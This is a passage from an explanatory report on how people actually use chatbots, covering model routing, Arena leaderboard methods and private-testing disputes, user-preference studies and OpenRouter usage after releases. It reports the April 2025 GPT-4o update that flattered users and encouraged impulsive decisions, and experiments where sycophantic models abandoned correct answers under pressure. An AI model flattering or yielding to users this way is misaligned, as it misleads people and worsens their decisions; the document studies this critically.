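Once the router worked, far more people got reasoning answers. According to Dataconomy (2025), Altman reported on 10 August that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures cover the first days after a heavily publicised launch, so curiosity may explain some of the rise. OpenAI was also raising subscribers' limits on reasoning after complaints about the launch, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit*, and it restored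 GPT-4o after users protested its removal. Even so, at least a sevenfold rise among free users in so short a time is hard to explain without the router. But 93% of free users still got no reasoning answers on a given day, so GPT-5's best scores didn't describe the answers they saw.

Four months later OpenAI removed the router for most people. Its release notes for 11 December 2025 announced the end of automatic switching to reasoning on the Free and Go plans. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that the new default was the fastest model in its series as well as the cheapest. The change affected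 hundreds of millions of people. The share of users who got reasoning answers probably fell, since very few free users had used reasoning before the router chose it for them, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures on this.

Subscribers kept automatic switching longer. OpenAI moved it into a settings menu in March 2026 and retired it for Plus and Pro as well on 14 September, except for safety purposes. According to an OpenAI help page, even asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer makes it switch. A subscriber who had relied on automatic switching could therefore have received less reasoning in late September than in August, while the top benchmark scores kept rising.

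### Speed, limits and price

People don't always want the most accurate answer if they have to wait for it. OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time in January 2026 because, according to its release notes, users preferred faster responses. It bases such changes on experiments in which it weighs answer quality against speed. Someone converting cups to grams while baking has little use for a model that thinks for half a minute first. On a benchmark that counts only correct answers, the slower setting would score better, or at least no worse.

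Message limits make usage figures hard to interpret, because people may want to send more messages than they are allowed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*, OpenAI lifted the limits on free text chats in August 2026 and made GPT-5.6 Luna the default in the same announcement. In OpenAI's own tests on financial, medical and legal questions, replies with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with the previous default. If free users sent more messages that autumn, the cause could have been the better model, the removal of the limits or the start of the school year.

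OpenAI could separate these with an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Outsiders can partly separate them by using donated chat histories to look at people who had rarely come near the old limit. If those people also sent more messages after August, lifting the limit can't be the main reason. Comparing their messages that autumn with those from the previous autumn would help remove the effect of the school year.

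Developers pay for every request they send through the API, but a subscriber's next message costs nothing extra. Price therefore mostly affects which plan ordinary users have, and the plan determines the model. The free year of Go in India could have raised use there without any change in the models. People on that offer would have had to decide whether to pay once it ended, so their use during the free year is weak evidence of whether they would continue.

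### Testing the version people will receive

These cases support a simple rule: evaluate the version that people will receive, with its default settings. If different people get different versions, the improvements can be averaged:

average improvement = Σ (share of replies from a version × improvement in that version)

Suppose a company's new reasoning model is 10 points better at some task and its new fast model is 2 points better. The company would most likely report the 10-point gain in its launch announcement. But if 7% of replies come from the reasoning model, the average improvement is 0.07 × 10 + 0.93 × 2, or about 2.6 points. If 24% do, it is about 3.9 points. Altman's 7% and 24% were shares of users, and the shares of replies were probably lower.

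Forecasters could test a chatbot by opening several accounts on the plan most people have and asking the old and new default models the same everyday questions. Unlike the auditors, they should leave search and memory on, because most people never change those settings. New accounts have no history to remember, so some testers should use accounts they have had for a while. They should ask each question several times because the app's answers vary. Wang and colleagues released software that can automate this, but they warn that a platform's terms may restrict automated use.

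The results also go out of date quickly. Between December 2025 and October 2026, ChatGPT's free default went from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Luna and then GPT-6 Luna. Not everyone gets all of a new version on the day it is announced. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May, its enhanced personalisation went to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web before free users, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A forecaster who expected that feature to change how most people use ChatGPT would have needed to count from the date free users received it.

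## Finding out what people want from a chatbot

Testing the version of a chatbot that people will receive shows how good its answers are, but people don't always prefer the better answer. Researchers can find out what people want by interviewing them, having them vote between two answers, collecting their ratings during ordinary use, or counting how many come back.

| Source | What people do | What it is evidence of |
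| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews and surveys | Describe what they hope for | What people believe they want, or think they should want |
| Preference votes | Pick the better of two answers | Which answer looks better on one reading |
| Ratings in use | Press thumbs up or thumbs down, or react in the chat | How the few people who react felt at that moment |
| Return visits | Open the chatbot again | Liking, but also habit, need and the lack of an alternative |

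Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should spend his savings on opening a café. In an interview, he would probably say he wants honest advice. If he saw two answers side by side, he might vote for the one that praised his plan. In the app, he most likely won't rate the answer. He may come back the next day for help with a menu, whatever he thought of the advice.

### What people say they hope for

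Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in 2026, is probably the largest interview study on the subject. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, using a fixed list of questions and generating its own follow-ups. Anthropic had first tried this tool on 1,250 professionals. Classifiers based on Claude then sorted the answers.

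Anthropic asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted it to take over routine tasks so they could do better work. Another 13.7% wanted help with personal growth or wellbeing, 13.5% wanted help organising their lives, and 11.1% wanted more free time. Only 5.6% mainly wanted help making things like music, games or books.

People's answers often changed during the interview. Many first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about life outside work. Someone who wanted AI to deal with email might then say they wanted more time with family. The second answer may be closer to the truth, or the follow-up question may have led people to give one that sounded nobler.

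Developers who ask users what a chatbot is for tend to hear about the life those users want, which they still have to turn into a product. For example, a wish for more time with family is hard to use in a forecast because it doesn't name a task. A model that writes better emails might free up that time, but so might an agent that fills in tax forms, or a shorter working week.

In the interviews, the most common worry was unreliability, which 26.7% of people mentioned. About 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted, and 10.8% that it was too agreeable or permissive, so a company that made its chatbot stricter would please some of these people and annoy others. Everyone interviewed was an active Claude user, so it isn't surprising that 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they hoped for.

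People say they value accuracy, but they don't always act on it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports another survey, in which people thought it was important to be able to judge whether an answer was true, especially on medical and legal questions, but didn't check answers consistently.

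### How votes become a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known collection of preference votes. Since 2023, visitors to its website have been able to type any message, read two unnamed models' answers and vote for the better one or declare a tie.

Ranking models by the percentage of votes they win would be unfair, because a model that met only weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating skill from pairwise contests. Every model gets a rating, R, and on the usual scale

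probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Software then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. The curve has the same shape as the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it uses an opponent's rating instead of a benchmark's difficulty.

If model A has a rating of 1,300 and model B has 1,200, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 64%. Leaving ties aside, people should therefore prefer A in 64 of 100 contests. With a gap of 20 points, A should win only 53%. That can move a model several places up the leaderboard, but someone who uses one chatbot at a time would hardly notice the difference.

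The ratings are also relative. If every model became twice as useful, the gaps between them could stay the same. A vote doesn't record how much better the winner was, or whether either answer was good. A slight preference for a livelier joke counts as much as a strong preference for the only answer that mentioned a dangerous drug interaction.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method also assumes that if model A beats model B, and B beats model C, then A will beat C. That may fail if people want different things for different tasks. One model might win on bedtime stories and lose on spreadsheets, and its single rating would then depend on how many visitors asked for stories.

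### Length, formatting and automated judges

People also vote partly on how an answer looks. In August 2024 the leaderboard's operators tried to correct for this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry calculation. They measured how each pair of answers differed in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and estimated how much each difference swayed votes. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

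That fits the experience of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he considered Claude 3.5 among the best models for daily tasks when it ranked far from the top of the leaderboard. But correcting for length can go too far. A longer answer may win because it contains a fact the person needed, and the correction would treat part of that advantage as style.

Votes are slow to collect, so benchmark designers often have a language model judge the answers instead. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tested how six such judges differ from people. One of their two sources was a set of 5,000 Arena contests in which a visitor had already voted. In simplified form, their method assumes that

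judge's score = β × people's preference + γ × feature of the answer

If the feature is length, for example, a γ of zero means the judge treats length as people do, and a negative γ means it marks long answers lower than people would. All six judges had a negative γ for length, from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The judges also gave less credit than people did for creative and engaging answers, and more credit for bold text.

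This is surprising, because earlier research found that automated judges were biased towards long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues think the results differ because they compared individual answers, while the earlier work compared whole systems. Their data can't show that length itself caused the disagreement, since longer answers differ from shorter ones in other ways.

On technical questions alone, there was no significant disagreement between people and automated judges. The smaller sample may have hidden some, but the pattern is plausible because both can see that a program doesn't run. To rate a message to an estranged brother, they have to decide what sounds sincere. Automated judges are therefore probably least reliable on the personal and practical writing that benchmarks already cover worst. However, correcting the judges with just 20 to 320 human ratings made them match people better.

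### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

Companies that care about a leaderboard have a reason to aim for votes. Singh and colleagues examined about two million contests involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model before publishing one. Meta tested 27 on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

Each rating depends partly on luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. A company that tests several versions and publishes only the best is therefore likely to publish one with a lucky rating. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

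They also objected that the data is shared unevenly. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

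Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an automated judge, so the training result shows nothing about human votes. On the central issue, the advantage from private testing, the two sides were far apart:

| Who made the estimate | Versions tested | Estimated gain |
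| --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues, in one passage | 10 | About 100 points |
| Singh and colleagues, in another passage | 20 | About 50 points |
| Arena | 50 | About 11 points, shrinking as new votes arrive |

Arena is more convincing on the size of the effect. The larger estimates come from a simulation whose result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ, and the paper's two figures don't agree. Given the margins of error in the experiment on identical copies, the best of ten such copies would score about 16 points too high by luck alone. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that would raise its expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%.

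But luck isn't the only problem. If the versions really differ, picking the one with the most votes gives a model that does better in the arena, which Arena regards as the purpose of a good benchmark. But this helps users only if the answers they vote for are the ones they want, and the ArenaHard experiment suggests that a model can get much better at one kind of contest without improving much elsewhere.

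Users may also not receive the version that won. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, which was different from the one developers could download. Arena promised to state its rules on private testing more clearly, mark retired models and label some new scores as provisional. These changes help with luck and secrecy, but quick votes still don't measure long-term use.

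### How few people react to an answer

Ratings from ordinary use avoid some of these problems because the people giving them have real tasks and aren't visiting a website to compare models. But most people give no rating. Rutgers University looked at what its panel wrote after ChatGPT answered political questions, and found any reaction to an answer in only 19% of those conversations.

A user's silence after an answer is hard to interpret. Someone who asks which documents to bring to a benefits office and then leaves may have got what they needed, or may have decided to phone the office instead. A wrong answer may also get no complaint, because the person hasn't yet found out that it's wrong.

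The reactions people did write were a weak check on accuracy. People requested evidence in only about one political conversation in 450 (0.22%), and pointed to a source of their own in about one in 280 (0.36%). In 80% of disputes over an answer, they mostly asserted a view they already held. A company that trained its model to avoid such disputes would therefore teach it to agree with people at least as much as to be right.

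Political conversations may not be typical, since people might complain more readily when a recipe fails or a formula returns an error. Rutgers also counted written reactions, not clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which take less effort. Companies that use those buttons still have to generalise from the users who press them to everyone else.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied on this kind of feedback in April 2025 and published two accounts of what went wrong. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had already updated GPT-4o five times since its launch, mainly to change its personality and helpfulness. In training each update, it scored the model's replies with several "reward signals", which measured things like whether a reply was correct, safe and liked by users.

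For the new update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI normally judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, so these tests combine three of the four kinds of evidence in this section.

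Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to its good test results than to the vague misgivings of a few experienced testers.

OpenAI began releasing the updated model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

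In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities, because one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. It later added that behaviour problems could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try models early and give more weight to expert testers' impressions.

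OpenAI hasn't published the results of the A/B test, so the episode is hard to interpret. The test may have been too short, since people can enjoy compliments at first and later tire of them. Or most users may have kept liking the new version while a minority complained loudly. OpenAI withdrew the update because it broke the company's own standards for the model, which would have been a good reason even if most users had liked it.

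### The protest over GPT-5

Four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. The new model had better benchmark scores, and OpenAI had designed it to be less effusive. Many users found it cold, and some asked for GPT-4o back. Some had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend, and others had built work routines around it.

The router's breakdown on the first day explains some of the complaints, but others were about losing GPT-4o's manner. Sam Altman said within about a day that Plus subscribers could keep using the old model, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying users. The following week OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

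OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share among people who had the option was higher, perhaps one or two percent. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people, so the protesters may not have been a tiny group. Some of the other users had presumably moved on because GPT-5's successors suited them better, or because they never opened the menu.

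A forecaster relying on benchmark scores would have missed the protest, and the protest itself would have led them to overestimate how many people would keep using the old model. It is also unclear whether users changed their minds between April and August, because the people who disliked the flattery in April may have been different from those who missed GPT-4o in August, and the version OpenAI brought back in August wasn't the one it had withdrawn in April.

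### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Researchers can avoid such confusion by randomly assigning people to more and less agreeable chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that endorsed them less often.

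People who used the agreeable chatbot rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to do something about the conflict, such as apologising. The woman with the estranged brother might give a high rating to a chatbot that made a reconciliation less likely.

Naveed and Fain varied agreeableness over a wider range. They tested GPT-5.4 mini without instructions and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others each use one to get feedback on their emails.

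People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, even though Naveed and Fain had told it to be polite. They rated the two sycophantic versions no better than the one without instructions. People who used the objective version didn't write noticeably better emails, so in this task they had no obvious reason to put up with it. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed small differences.

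In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that extra flattery can put people off. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, with either no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weak.

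These results are compatible because the studies compared different levels of sycophancy. Ordinary models are already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was inclined to do, which was about average compared with the 102 other models they checked. Cheng and colleagues compared roughly that level with a lower one, and people preferred the ordinary level. The other two studies tested higher levels, and approval stayed the same or fell.

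| Study | Less agreeable than an ordinary model | More agreeable than an ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Lower ratings | Not tested |
| Naveed and Fain | Lower ratings | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Not tested | Lower ratings |

The most likely explanation is that companies have already settled near the amount of agreement most people like. If so, a new model that corrects users more often could be more accurate and less popular. The tasks differ too much to be sure, since a person probably wants more sympathy about a quarrel than about an investment.

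The studies' results differ more on how chatbots affect people's decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but didn't reverse it. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected a chatbot to push people further towards what they already wanted to do. But even a biased adviser mentions some facts and objections that a person hadn't considered, and people who expect flattery can discount the flattery.

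Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI, so their experiments can't show whether using an ordinary chatbot is worse than using none. They do show that a less agreeable chatbot would have left people more willing to make peace. People thinking about their own quarrels may also be much worse at discounting praise than people dividing a sum of money in an experiment.

### Whether votes and visits show what people want

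Economists often treat people's choices as better evidence of what they want than their statements, because people can say things without having to act on them. Conlon and Schwardmann's results give some support to that view of chatbots. The more sycophantic version was not more popular, which suggests that people don't simply crave flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that models had become more sycophantic over time, or that frequent users were more easily misled.

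Cheng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their own experiments. They argue that people return to a chatbot that makes them feel right, that companies have little reason to discourage this, and that training on user ratings makes the next model even more agreeable. The GPT-4o update is a clear example of such training making a model more agreeable. However, OpenAI reversed the update within days, which suggests that concern for its reputation can give a company a reason to make its chatbot less agreeable.

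In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested more directly which chatbot people choose for personal advice. They had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and pick one to continue with. The 54.6% who picked the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

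Wanting to feel understood is reasonable, so it would be too quick to call this an impulse. But another group in the same research said they valued emotional support much more from people close to them than from AI. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. A person could reasonably choose the chatbot that feels best each evening and still not want to become less satisfied with their social life.

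Return visits are also ambiguous. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 331 (75%) were still using chatbots, which a company would probably count as success. But the study links sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Without random assignment, it can't rule out that people whose lives were getting worse kept using the app for comfort. The 75% is probably too high as a retention rate, because 743 of the original 1,182 participants never answered the second survey, and they may well have included people who had lost interest in chatbots.

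Taking the chatbot away gives better evidence of what people want from it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks, and blocked the main assistants on their computers. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.1 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some had asked friends or colleagues their questions instead. The two groups spent about the same amount of time working.

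Taking a break from the chatbot had no significant effect on people's mood or general well-being, so the result isn't evidence that their daily use was a mistake. The study also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who valued it most weren't in it. Two weeks after the break, those who had taken it reported using AI less than the others did, but in the subset of participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference wasn't significant.

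The dispute hardly matters for a forecast of next month's messages, because a visit made on impulse counts the same as any other. It matters more over a year or two, since people may give up a habit they regret, and companies may change a product that they or the public come to see as harmful, as OpenAI did in April 2025. To find out how much of today's use could change for these reasons, researchers could ask people to rate an answer when they receive it and again months later, once they know how things turned out. For example, the man with the café might give the encouraging answer five stars in the first week and one star after seeing the accounts.

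## Measuring how use changes when a better model is released

A forecaster can also look at what people did after earlier releases. A release is a natural experiment, an event that changes something for many people at a known time without a researcher arranging it. Nobody randomly assigns people to get the new model, as a researcher would in a real experiment, so the forecaster has to estimate what people would have done without it.

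### Separating a spike from a lasting rise

The usual method is to measure how much people used the product before the release and how fast that use was changing, then extend that trend past the release. Any use above the trend is the release's apparent effect. This estimate is more informative after three months than in the first week, when many people are only trying the model out.

In the week before each of two hypothetical releases, people sent the chatbot 100 million messages, and the weekly total was growing by 2 million each week.

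| Week after release | Earlier trend (millions) | Release A | Release B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 102 | 150 | 130 |
| 4 | 108 | 121 | 134 |
| 12 | 124 | 124 | 150 |

Release A had the stronger launch, but its effect had disappeared by week 12. Someone who compared week 12 only with the week before the release would attribute a 24% rise to Release A that would have happened anyway. Release B added 28 million messages in its first week and still added 26 million in week 12.

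The new model's own figures would exaggerate even Release B's effect, because people also move over from older models. Suppose the new model handles 110 million messages in week 12 and the older ones handle 40 million. Without the release, the older models would have handled 124 million, so they lost 84 million:

share taken from older models = use lost by older models ÷ use of the new model = 84 / 110, or about 76%

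Economists call this share a diversion ratio. The remaining 24% is new use.

Comparing use before and after a release isolates the effect of the better model only if nothing else changed at the same time, which is rarely true of a product launch. A price cut or a free trial can raise use without a better model, and publicity attracts people who might have tried the new model even if it were no better. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, a 2026 study of Reddit discussions about major releases, found that users' reactions also depended on access, reliability and whether they could keep the old model.

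New features that arrive around the same time as a better model are another problem. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) shows one way to deal with them. It compares people who started using ChatGPT before 5 February 2025 with people who started later, when everyone could use its search feature. It compares them at the same number of weeks after they started, so both groups are equally new to ChatGPT. The later group's use of ordinary search engines declined sooner, as one would expect if the feature mattered. But late adopters may differ from early adopters in other ways.

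### Three releases on OpenRouter

The best public data on releases comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. It publishes the number of tokens each model handles per day. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used the figures for 11 January to 11 April 2025 to study three releases.

| New model | Its own use | Use of other models |
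| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Rose quickly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but rivals did not |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Overtook comparable models | No matching fall |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Rose quickly, but stayed below Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No obvious change |

In each case, use jumped and then stabilised within a few weeks, although use of Gemini 2.5 Pro kept growing at a slower pace. Fradkin concludes that the Claude model mostly replaced its predecessor, while the two Gemini models expanded the market.

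The evidence for replacement is stronger than the evidence for expansion. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day during those three months, so a rival model whose use stayed level may have been missing out on users it would otherwise have gained. A developer who moved to OpenRouter from Google's own API would also look like new demand. The Gemini 2.5 Pro case is the weakest, because the available version was at first free and rate-limited, and the data end less than three weeks after its launch.

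Benchmark scores would not have predicted that developers would use Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored 72.9% on the coding benchmark Aider polyglot, while Claude scored 60.4% without its reasoning mode and cost more than twice as much per input token. Fradkin suggests that developers may have valued Claude's brand, its integration with coding tools or some quality that the benchmark didn't measure. Limits on the free version of Gemini may also have reduced its use.

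### Whether a release raises total use

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended this work to six releases on OpenRouter and two on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Claude 4 Sonnet took over much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's use, as 3.7 had done with 3.5, but many developers kept using the older version. On Azure, the share of firms using the existing leading models fell steeply as soon as GPT-4o arrived.

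Total use on OpenRouter, by contrast, hardly departed from its trend when new models came out. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released in August 2025. It was free in a popular coding app, so its price may have mattered more than its ability.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports the same smooth growth in a larger data set, OpenRouter's records for individual accounts. Weekly use grew from 11.4 billion tokens in January 2024 to 15.6 trillion in April 2026, and the growth wasn't concentrated around any one release.

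Better models may still have caused much of that growth. Developers can take months to build a product around a new ability, and by then any increase in use looks like part of the existing trend. Because this method can detect only sudden changes after a single release, it misses the gradual effect of many releases.

It is easier to see that developers change models quickly. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been released by February 2025. A forecaster who correctly predicts that developers will adopt a new model within weeks could still be wrong to expect them to use AI more as a result.

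### How much scores and prices explain

Demirer and colleagues matched each model to its score on an index that combines eight benchmarks, then assigned each token the score of the model that handled it. The median token's score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. In the 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis interpret this as firms responding to lower prices by buying better models instead of just saving money.

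But most use did not go to the best models. In December 2025 the top score was above 0.7, while 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average also varied by task:

| Use | Average score of the models used |
| --- | --- |
| Programming | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 0.37 |
| Translation | 0.32 |

A new record score is more likely to change which models programmers use than which models translation apps use, because developers of those apps could already have bought much higher-scoring models and mostly didn't.

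The effect of price is less clear. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open model and estimated that a 1% lower price goes with about 1.1% more tokens. Much of this could come from customers switching between sellers, and OpenRouter's software favours cheaper sellers unless the customer chooses one. Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with more detailed data and found no statistically significant effect. Neither estimate measures how much total use would grow if every model became cheaper.

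### Why cheaper open models don't win more of the market

Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens was only about 25% in January 2025. It reached 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that some customers chose closed models that were more expensive and scored lower than an available open one. They estimate that switching these customers to better open models would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. That figure assumes that models with higher scores are more useful, an assumption a forecaster needs to test.

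A developer may stay with a closed model because switching could mean rewriting and retesting software, because they trust a familiar company more, or because they don't want to use a model from China. The closed model may also be better at something the benchmarks don't measure. Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in open models' share in late 2025 to popular closed models from xAI, including the heavily subsidised Grok Code Fast 1.

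Borri and colleagues report that by mid-April 2026, open models accounted for 48.4% of tokens but only 15.3% of spending. A forecast that open models would catch up with closed models would have been nearly right about tokens but badly wrong about spending.

### Roleplay as a leading use of open models

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. The researchers work at OpenRouter and a16z, an investment firm that has funded it. They found that roleplay made up about 52% of open-model tokens, far ahead of programming at 15–20%. The roleplay was mostly text-based games, conversations with invented characters and interactive stories. Open models suit roleplay because they often have fewer content restrictions and developers can customise them.

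Demirer and colleagues used an index of eight benchmarks, none of which tests whether a model can keep a story going. DeepSeek's R1 became famous as a reasoning model, but roleplay and casual chat often accounted for more than two-thirds of the tokens DeepSeek's models handled on OpenRouter.

The 52% is a share of tokens, though, not of people or messages. A chat app usually resends the earlier conversation with every new message, so long conversations use many tokens. If each exchange in a story adds 200 tokens and the app resends everything, fifty exchanges use 255,000 tokens, the same number as 1,275 separate 200-token questions. This may partly explain why OpenAI's figure for games and role play, 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, is so much lower. The users and the content rules also differ.

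The classification is rough, too. It covers about 0.25% of prompts and uses at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The roleplay category also includes adult content and some other creative dialogue.

### Which users stay with a model

Aubakirova and colleagues also measured retention for each month's cohort of new users. About 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later, far more than in later cohorts. With GPT-4o mini, only the launch cohort lasted. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no lasting cohort, although developers had adopted it quickly. Some DeepSeek cohorts shrank, then grew again as people came back.

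The researchers call their explanation the "Glass Slipper" effect. They think some users have a task that no existing model can do, and try each new model on it until one works. Suppose a delivery firm needs software to read its drivers' handwriting. Once a model can do this reliably, the firm builds its system around that model and has little reason to switch to a slightly better one.

This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. The researchers had no access to what people wrote, so they couldn't check whether the early users had tasks that older models had failed at. They inferred a good fit from high retention, which is also what they wanted to explain.

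A simpler explanation is that the people who try a model first tend to be experienced users. Many of Claude 4 Sonnet's first users had probably come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because use of the older model fell by about as much as use of the new one rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available on OpenRouter in a free experimental version since spring, so some of the June cohort may already have been regular users. Borri and colleagues found that 6.9% of experienced accounts were still active on a model in the twelfth week after first using it, compared with 4.4% of other accounts.

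Timing may also matter. Someone who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in August 2025 had only weeks with it before Anthropic released its successor at the end of September, while the May cohort had four months. Anyone who then moved to the newer Claude would count as lost, even if they used Claude more than before. But timing can't explain why about 40% of the May cohort were still using the old model in October.

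| Source | Group | Time after first use | Still active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | The two best-known early cohorts | Fifth month | About 40% |
| Borri and colleagues | New accounts at each of five leading companies | Twelfth week | 6–13% |
| Borri and colleagues | New users of a closed model | Twelfth week | 5.4% |
| Borri and colleagues | New users of an open model | Twelfth week | 4.8% |

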